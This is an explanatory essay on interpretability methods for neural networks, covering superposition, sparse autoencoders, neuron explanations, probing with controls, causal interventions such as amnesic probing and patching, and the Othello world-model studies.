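The network fails when two concepts that are not neighbours occur together. Each of their units gets only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is too little, so the network misses both concepts. The unit for the concept between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network wrongly indicates that this concept is present.

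If each concept independently appears in 1% of inputs, this happens about once in 2,000 inputs. Giving each unit one concept and ignoring the other three would instead miss something in about 3% of inputs. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when concepts are rare, but not when they are common and often collide.

Both units in this example are polysemantic, and the combination of concepts each one responds to is arbitrary. If the concepts are equally rare and independent, any order around the circle works equally well. Someone who finds that the first unit responds to dogs and hearts learns only where training happened to put those concepts.

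However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two units output s + d and s − d, where s and d again mark sentences about sport and sentences with dates. Each unit responds to both properties, but the two units encode only two properties, and averaging their activations gives s exactly. The features are rotated relative to the units, but they don't overlap.

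*Zoom In* also gave more direct evidence, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog units in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah had found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing information about the car there for later units to use. Cammarata now writes that no later unit uses that combination, that he never saw another such circuit, and that he knows of no other in print. This removes the best-known example from image networks but doesn't affect the argument from the toy models. Superposition is also more useful in a language model, which has to represent many more rare concepts than a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

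### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does overlap its features, a person has to separate them before reading them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

where x is the layer's activation vector and f is a much longer list of feature activations. E, D, b and c are learned weights, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. D is the dictionary, and each of its columns is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training runs the original network on a large amount of text, collects the activation vectors, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

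‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. Researchers fix the length of D's columns at 1, since otherwise training could make the activations tiny and the columns huge. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The formula doesn't measure what the features mean or what the original network does with x. Researchers hope that if a network combines rare features, describing its activations with as few features as possible will recover those rare features.

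In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic examined individual neurons in a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A team member rated neurons and dictionary features without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. The score, out of 14, combined the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the effect on the next word. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12.

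This comparison was well designed, although it relied on one rater, and it convinced many people that features were the right thing to study. It measured how readable the features are, not whether the network computes with them. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders also produce describable features for networks with random weights.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others were more specific versions of features it already had. The researchers also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so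 the original features were not the smallest pieces.

The penalty is one reason for this. Suppose a layer stores colour along one direction and shape along another at right angles to it, and the picture shows a blue square. With separate features for "blue" and "square", each with an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature can point halfway between the two directions and rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. A dictionary with enough features will therefore have separate ones for blue squares, red squares and blue circles, even if the network never combines colour and shape.

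Features also turned out to be less specific than they first seemed. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. It also reports that different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model.

### One language model explains another

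Another approach kept the neurons and replaced the human reader. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The procedure for each neuron was as follows:

1. GPT-4 received passages that activated the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation.
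2. GPT-4 then received only that explanation and some new passages, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This method is better than most close reading because the explanation is fixed before the test. Most explanations failed the test. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance, which takes a correlation of about 0.7. The new passages in that test included some that strongly activated the neuron. With only random passages, the share fell to 0.2%.

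Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the same explanations in two ways in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The first test was whether a neuron activates on all the text that fits its explanation and on no other text. A neuron explained as "names of months", for example, should respond to "May" and "October" but not to "Monday". The second was whether the model uses the neuron to carry this information, in which case replacing its activation with one from a sentence about another month should change the output accordingly. Even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident, error rates were high on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

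### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata proposes a different reason for most of the remaining mixtures, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that, and so on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though the mixture might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. The idea first appeared in a little-noticed part of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), on which Cammarata also worked.

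Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated features when they run out of units, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their units covered broader categories. For example, a small version had one unit for many kinds of car, while larger versions divided them among several units. The two theories predict different results here, but Cammarata himself decided which units were easy to interpret.

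The figures for language models have attracted more attention, but they are harder to compare.

| Network | Neurons examined | Criterion | Share that met it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 | Explanation accounts for over half of the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audits | One main job per pole | About 90% |

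In Qwen3-32B, a further 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation. The distinction matters in newer language models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g) × u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero when g is well below zero and close to g when g is well above zero. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending mainly on u, and the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the network. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs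 could be unrelated. In GPT-2 XL, activations hardly go below zero, so a neuron effectively has one pole.

The 2023 and 2026 criteria also test for different things. Suppose 1% of the words in a collection are mentions of Colorado, and a neuron responds to 40% of those mentions and to nothing else. The label "Colorado" would then have a correlation of 0.63 with the neuron's activations. The neuron would fail the 2023 criterion because the label doesn't predict which mentions activate it, but it would pass the 2026 criterion because everything it responds to is about Colorado.

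thezvi makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%. Even the two GPT-2 XL figures can't be compared directly, since both the criterion and the tools changed. Random sampling of 500 neurons adds an uncertainty of only about four points either way, so the sample is large enough. What is missing is a score for the same 500 neurons, with their new descriptions, under the 2023 procedure. That would show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions.

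Cammarata acknowledges how much his figures depend on judgement. Counting weaker activations gives a neuron more related meanings. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. When he counts only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the small samples he studied most closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any one score as precise, and thinks why things share a neuron matters more than how many do.

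### Testing the descriptions

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the technical companion paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, layers divide neurons into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

They first showed that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at each step, the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

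After that, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these in several ways. In one test, a model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But even an overly broad description can score this well. Suppose a neuron responds to 0.1% of the passages in a collection, and its description fits all of those and 5% of the rest. On an equal mixture of activating and random passages, someone using the description would be right about 97% of the time. Yet only about 2% of all the passages in the collection that fit the description would activate the neuron.

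Another test is harder to pass with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which increased the network's loss, and then replaced its real activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the increase in loss that could be reversed. The description therefore captured much of what the neuron contributed to the rest of the network. They also used descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the strongest activations, but not that they fit moderate ones.

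Emphasizing strong activations can overlook weak signals, which Lampinen and colleagues showed can matter as much to the output as strong ones. Average loss can stay low while a rare ability gets much worse. inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure leaves out a group of neurons that is always on. With those included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% of them, still a small share, to stay within the same increase in loss.

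### Does one meaning have to mean one kind of input?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on the modular addition network, is not persuaded by Cammarata's essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found it interesting but not "a significant update to the big picture". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of the neurons in the essay still look polysemantic.

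Part of this is a disagreement over what counts as a unit with one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards that researchers use. The unit may have to respond to a coherent set of inputs, detect one concept reliably, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one of these standards and fail another.

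*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, but passwords and the Bible seem like an arbitrary mixture to someone who looks only at the inputs. An existing machine-written description of when the neuron activates didn't mention "John".

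Shone and Dunlap argue that earlier work focused too much on what activates a neuron and too little on what the neuron contributes. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the running total that the layers share, so the direction of its contribution depends only on the activation's sign. A single direction could still mix unrelated concepts, but they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

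This is a good reply to the claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but the John neuron alone still can't show whether the model is processing a question about computer security or scripture. Cammarata's definition suits someone tracing how the model reaches an output, while Nanda's stricter one suits someone who wants to identify what the model is processing.

It may also be impossible for a neuron to fail the looser definition. In the passages thezvi quotes, Cammarata says that calling a neuron polysemantic is often a claim about the observer, who has not yet found a good explanation. He also describes a neuron for the righteous feeling of finding that a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. The neuron may detect exactly that. But if descriptions can be this elaborate, and failing to find one counts against the observer, then an ingenious observer can give almost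 any set of examples a single meaning. The BERT study's warning about clear patterns in a neuron's strongest examples applies here too.

### From parts to the whole

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. This would hold even if every label were correct. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is a joke, but the logic is sound. In the toy network, too, correct labels were not enough to show what the network computed without the outgoing weights.

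The number of neurons makes this worse. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 needs about 187,000. If 2–4% of those were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audits of a larger related model, that would be roughly 3,700 to 7,500 neurons per token.

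A particular behavior may depend on relatively few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora and colleagues traced which neurons affect a model's output on specific tasks, and found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. When a model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the state, and changing them changed the answer.

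This weakens one of the main reasons for training sparse autoencoders, since researchers had expected their features to give shorter circuits. It also lets researchers study the network itself instead of an imperfect reconstruction of it. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviors. But finding a short circuit for a chosen task doesn't rule out other computation in the network, and Nanda worries about combinations nobody thought to look for.

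Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each solved word limits what the others can be. He thinks understanding the whole network may turn out easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, though he calls the strongest version of this idea highly speculative. The comparison holds only if wrong labels lead to visible contradictions, as wrong words in a crossword usually do, and labels as flexible as "V shape" might not.

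### Discovery or storytelling

Researchers can test whether a label is a discovery by writing it down first and then using it to make predictions. For 4e:55, they would have to specify in the label what counts as a V and how strongly the unit should respond to one. People who know only the label would then predict the unit's activation on new photographs, drawn from its whole activation range and not just the top. Some photographs should show Vs without cats or cars, such as arrowheads and folded napkins, and others should show cats and cars without Vs. A second group would make predictions from the old label, "cat faces and car fronts". If the V drives the unit, the first group's predictions should be clearly better, especially for Vs without cats or cars.

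An accidental test of this kind supports Cammarata's view. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". Because he had labeled the neuron before he knew what the addresses contained, this is much better evidence than a pattern found in a grid of familiar images.

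It would also help to know how often people find a single meaning where there is none. Researchers could mix the strongest examples of two randomly chosen neurons and give them to the same labellers as if they came from one. The 90% figure would be impressive if the labellers found a main job for 5% of these fake neurons, but much less so if they found one for 60%. This check is as important for machine labellers as for human ones, because a language model can produce a plausible common theme for almost any list.

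Retraining networks can test these explanations with less reliance on labels. If superposition groups things arbitrarily, networks that start from different random weights should form different groups. Recursive generalization predicts that the groups will have something in common each time, and that records from training will show one meaning developing from another.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on unfamiliar text, including gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training. A label that works on ordinary web pages could fail on all of these. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, and prompts of this sort would be a sensible part of it, since ordinary text is where a hidden fault is least likely to show.

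## Probes and interventions: what a layer contains and what the network uses

Researchers who train probes choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and look for it in a whole layer at once, whereas those who read neurons start with a single unit and try to work out its meaning. Because the label is chosen in advance, there is no need to debate it afterwards, and anyone can measure the probe's accuracy. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, as with the unit h3 in the toy network, and it can also compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the layer.

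### Probing every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of the form

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activation vector, and W and b are the probe's own weights and constants. Wh + b gives one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W and b while the network stays frozen. The training problem is convex, so there are no inferior solutions to get stuck in, and a high error can't be blamed on an unlucky start.

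Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict a photograph's category from each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. The probes' error was 99% on the input, 88% after the third block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. This steady decline surprised them, because training directly rewards making the categories easy to separate only at the last layer. A linear probe could extract far more information about the category from the late blocks than from the pixels, even though no block contained more of it than the pixels did.

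Probes can also expose a fault that the network's performance hides. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad classifier of handwritten digits, 128 layers deep, with a shortcut that carried the input past the first half. It trained successfully, but they did not know whether the first half would become useful. Probes showed that no useful signal passed through that half, even though its weights weren't zero.

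In a smaller digit network, however, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that had not yet been trained. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, but unlike a thermometer, a probe is trained on what it measures.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A probe could predict parts of speech well from a layer that identifies each word but contains nothing about grammar. The probe could memorise the usual part of speech of every word in its training set, and this would work because most words nearly always have the same one.

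*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech. Each word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No language model can have learned these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

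They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For its first layer, the percentages were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so almost all its extra capacity went into memorising. Making the hidden layer much smaller helped limit this, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

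Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in the first layer because words are easier to identify there. A probe on an untrained network built on top of ELMo's basic word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. Someone comparing only accuracies might conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech, because it beat the untrained network by only 0.3 percentage points.

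The large probe often mislabelled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe found "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. But on the harder task of finding which word another word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer got 92.3% right and the simplest probe 89.0%, so a strict preference for simple probes could miss information that ELMo holds.

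Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but objected to this one. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, while in the control task "love" always has the same tag. The ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, so the two accuracies measure rather different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model to do the task instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the evidence from the other tests. Success on random tags also depends on the layer, which has to make the words identifiable. I would therefore trust selectivity more for comparing two sizes of the same probe than for comparing different kinds.

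### Counting the effort

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs, but not how hard it was to reach that performance. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures both with a single number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to have the labels too.

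In one version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on. The total is

t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

where t is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to each later label. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. A blind guess among 45 tags costs about 5.5. If the layer makes the rule easy to learn, the probe becomes confident early and the message is short.

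| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

In the first row, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because these vectors ignore context, and only the real tags depend on it. But the probe needed many more examples to learn the random tags, which made their description length longer.

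The other version of the method instead includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights in its total, which for the first layer was 85 kilobits with real tags and 470 with random ones. It also prunes the probe during training. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. Voita and Titov did not have to choose the probe's size by hand, and their results barely changed with the random seed, whereas accuracy ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the seed.

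Description lengths still need to be compared with those from untrained networks. In a second set-up, the description length was 462 kilobits with the basic word vectors, 192 with the trained first layer, and 294 with a first layer that had random weights. So mixing in context at random accounted for about 60% of the saving. A short description also doesn't show that the network uses the information. The toy network's h3 would give x1 a very short description, although the network doesn't use that information.

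### Running the probe backwards

Identifying speakers and identifying speech sounds are different tasks, so comparing probes' accuracies on them doesn't show which property matters more to a layer. In the speech model wav2vec2, for example, probe accuracy at the best layer for each task was 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for speech sounds. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) put the two properties on one scale by reversing the probe. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activations from acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and vocabulary. They measured the share of the activations' variance that the probe fails to explain (1 − R²), then left out one group of properties, refitted the probe and recorded how much that share grew.

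The ordinary probe and the encoding probe gave very different results for a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its top layers, the ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds better than the baseline. But leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference, while leaving out the speaker left nearly all of the variance unexplained. In a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, an ordinary probe could decode the speaker, but the speaker explained very little of the variance.

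The method also helps separate properties that tend to occur together. Many words are nearly always nouns, so a probe for nouns may be detecting individual words instead of their part of speech. In BERT, leaving out grammar made the reconstruction worse even when word vectors were included, so the activations reflect some grammar that those word vectors don't account for.

Shen and colleagues warn that a group with more numbers tends to explain more. When they compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vocabulary's contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original value. A more basic problem is that an encoding probe would give a low rank to the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network because the feature varied little, even though it mattered to the output. The speaker-recognition model may well ignore speech sounds in its top layers, but testing that requires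 an intervention.

### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), tested whether networks encode information they don't need for their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and arranged the data so that a property such as the tense of the verb could not help. Probes could still decode the property. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, rather than from training on the task. In artificial data, probes could decode a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. A probe's success therefore doesn't even show that the information was useful for the training task.

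Newer models keep a great deal of information that the question doesn't ask for. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained some object. Linear probes on the hidden layers could predict the colours, materials and number of the *other* objects almost perfectly. Some unrequested information also reached the output. If the question was about a blue sphere, the scores the model gave to possible next words also revealed the sphere's size and material. Whether the model "uses" the material depends on which output we mean, since the material can affect the scores without changing a yes to a no. A general-purpose model might also need this information for the next question.

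Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure decodable and used information separately in *From Representation to Readout*. Their decodable score is how much better a linear probe trained on a layer predicts the next word than overall word frequencies do. For the used score, they replaced the probe with the model's own output step, applied directly to that layer. In early layers, the decodable score was positive but the used score was negative. Some kinds of further training changed the decodable score by at most 0.10 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) but lowered the used score by up to 0.83. So training can leave information in place but change how readily the output step can read it. The name "used" is misleading, though, because a middle layer can use early information that is never in the output step's format, and the score would miss that.

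### Removing a property

A more direct test is to delete the information and see what happens. If a probe detects a property along the direction w, the simplest deletion, as Barez and colleagues describe it, replaces the activation vector h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This removes the component of h along w. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the step with new probes until no linear probe could recover the property, then ran the rest of BERT's computation on the result. The task was to predict each word of a sentence from an input that included that word. BERT's normal accuracy on this task was 94%.

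| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | BERT's accuracy afterwards | BERT's accuracy after deleting as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

Probes could find where phrases start, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's performance on this task. The property that probes predicted most accurately was also not the one whose removal hurt performance most. The random deletions are an essential control because removing parts of speech took out 264 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many could hurt performance whatever they contained.

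The toy network with three hidden units shows how a deletion can mislead. A probe reads x1 from h3, and deleting that direction leaves y unchanged. Another probe reads x2 from h1 − h3, so its direction w is (1, 0, −1). For the input (0, 1), the hidden layer is (1, 0, 0). Deleting w turns it into (0.5, 0, 0.5), and y drops from 1 to 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the network uses x2 but not x1, when it treats them identically. The results differ because the probe for x2 overlaps with h1, which the output depends on. Repeating the deletion for x1 would correct this mistake, because the next probe for x1 would also rely on h1, but the second deletion would do so by destroying the sum of the inputs.

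An unchanged output after a deletion also doesn't prove that the network ignored the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have a second copy of it or another route to the same output. Deleting what linear probes can find may also leave some of the information encoded nonlinearly.

### A board inside a network

The best-known case of a probe and an intervention agreeing involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on about 20 million random games, written as lists of moves. The training data included no boards or rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal about 0.01% of the time.

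The network that Li and colleagues trained on Othello games might have predicted legal moves by learning which moves tend to follow which. They used probes to test whether it kept track of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

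They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of wrong moves, either missing or illegal, from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards matter most because the network can't have memorised what usually follows them.

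The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes got more than 99% of squares right in the later layers, and simply adding a vector to the activations changed the network's moves about as reliably as the earlier method had. To see why colour was difficult, let m be +1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black if m × t is +1 and white if it is −1. A layer that stores m and t separately determines the colour, but no weighted sum of the two gives it, as in the toy network's "exactly one input" problem.

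Even with Othello, the interventions show that the network uses a record of the board, but not how it computes that record from the moves. Othello was also a favourable case, because anyone who knows the game would think to look for a record of the board.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a weaker kind of agreement in a language model that had to recall which items in a prompt went together. In one test, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B failed 271 of 400 trials. Adding a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's answer repaired 174 of these failures and raised accuracy across all trials from 32% to 75%. A random vector of the same length repaired 21. Near the start of training, the same treatment had repaired only 3 of 324 failures. The probe had therefore found a direction that the later layers respond to, but Ravulapalli and Chadha do not conclude that the model normally uses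 it. The added vector was half as long as the activation vector, which is a large change.

### When an intervention misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described how patching can make an idle part of a network look important. Suppose f is a property with the value +1 or −1, and a layer has two units, c and d. Unit c equals f but has no effect on the output. Unit d is always 0, though the output would respond if it ever changed. The real value of f reaches the output by a route around this layer:

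y = f + 2d

For an input with f = −1, the layer is (−1, 0) and y is −1. Patching in the whole layer from an input with f = +1 changes the layer to (1, 0) and leaves y at −1, as it should. Suppose that we instead patch only the layer's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This component is −0.5 times (1, 1) for the original input and +0.5 times (1, 1) for the other, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the layer becomes (0, 1). The output is then −1 + 2 = 1, the same as it would be for f = +1.

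The patch converted the difference in c, which does not affect the output, into a change in d, which never varies in normal use. A researcher who saw only the second result would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries f to the output. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are likely to find directions like this one. Makelov and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to name who receives something. Patching that direction in a layer changed the model's answers, although patching the entire layer had little effect.

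Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples depended heavily on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is partly about what to call an illusion. Whichever side is right, comparing a direction with its whole layer takes little compute and is enough to reveal the problem in the example above.

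Even a sound intervention may not show which weights to edit to change a fact. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer recalls a fact about it. They then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brings the fact back. Barez and colleagues describe tracing as an established first step in choosing which weights to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing helps with that choice by editing facts in different layers of the language model GPT-J. They found that the tracing results hardly helped predict where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone was a far better predictor.

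Editing one layer can change a transformer's output even if the model normally relies on a different layer, because the layers add their contributions to a running total. Suppose one layer contributes 5 and another contributes 0. We can raise the total to 8 by changing the second layer's contribution to 3, which leaves the first layer's 5 in place. Tracing may therefore have correctly found what the model relies on when it recalls a fact, even if the fact is easiest to override at a different layer.

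All these experiments start with a property that somebody thought of. Li and colleagues looked for black and white, so a linear analysis of their network would have missed the board. Researchers could not have deleted or patched "mine" and "yours" until someone thought to look for them. The Othello network's legal moves were a strong hint that something was missing, since the network had to get them from somewhere. When a language model behaves well in every test, researchers have no such hint that they have missed a property that matters only in rare situations.

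### Rules for drawing conclusions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules, numbered 0 to 5, for getting from observations to claims about mechanisms. The rules are based largely on the history of neuroscience. The right-hand column below is my assessment of how far someone can get by looking at activations without changing them.

| Rule | What researchers should establish | What inspection alone can do |
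| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | How much the finding depends on the way they measured it | Most of it: repeat the analysis with other probes, data and controls |
| 1 | Whether neurons, features, circuits or larger patterns are the right thing to study | Part of it: check whether the property remains decodable without the chosen units |
| 2 | Whether the network uses the information | Show that the information is there to be used |
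| 3 | What a component does, beyond the fact that it matters | Suggest possibilities |
| 4 | How the components depend on one another | Suggest possibilities |
| 5 | What stays the same across training runs, tasks and models | Compare representations, but not the mechanisms behind them |

Rules 2 to 4 normally require interventions, because the weights of a large network contain too many routes to follow by eye.

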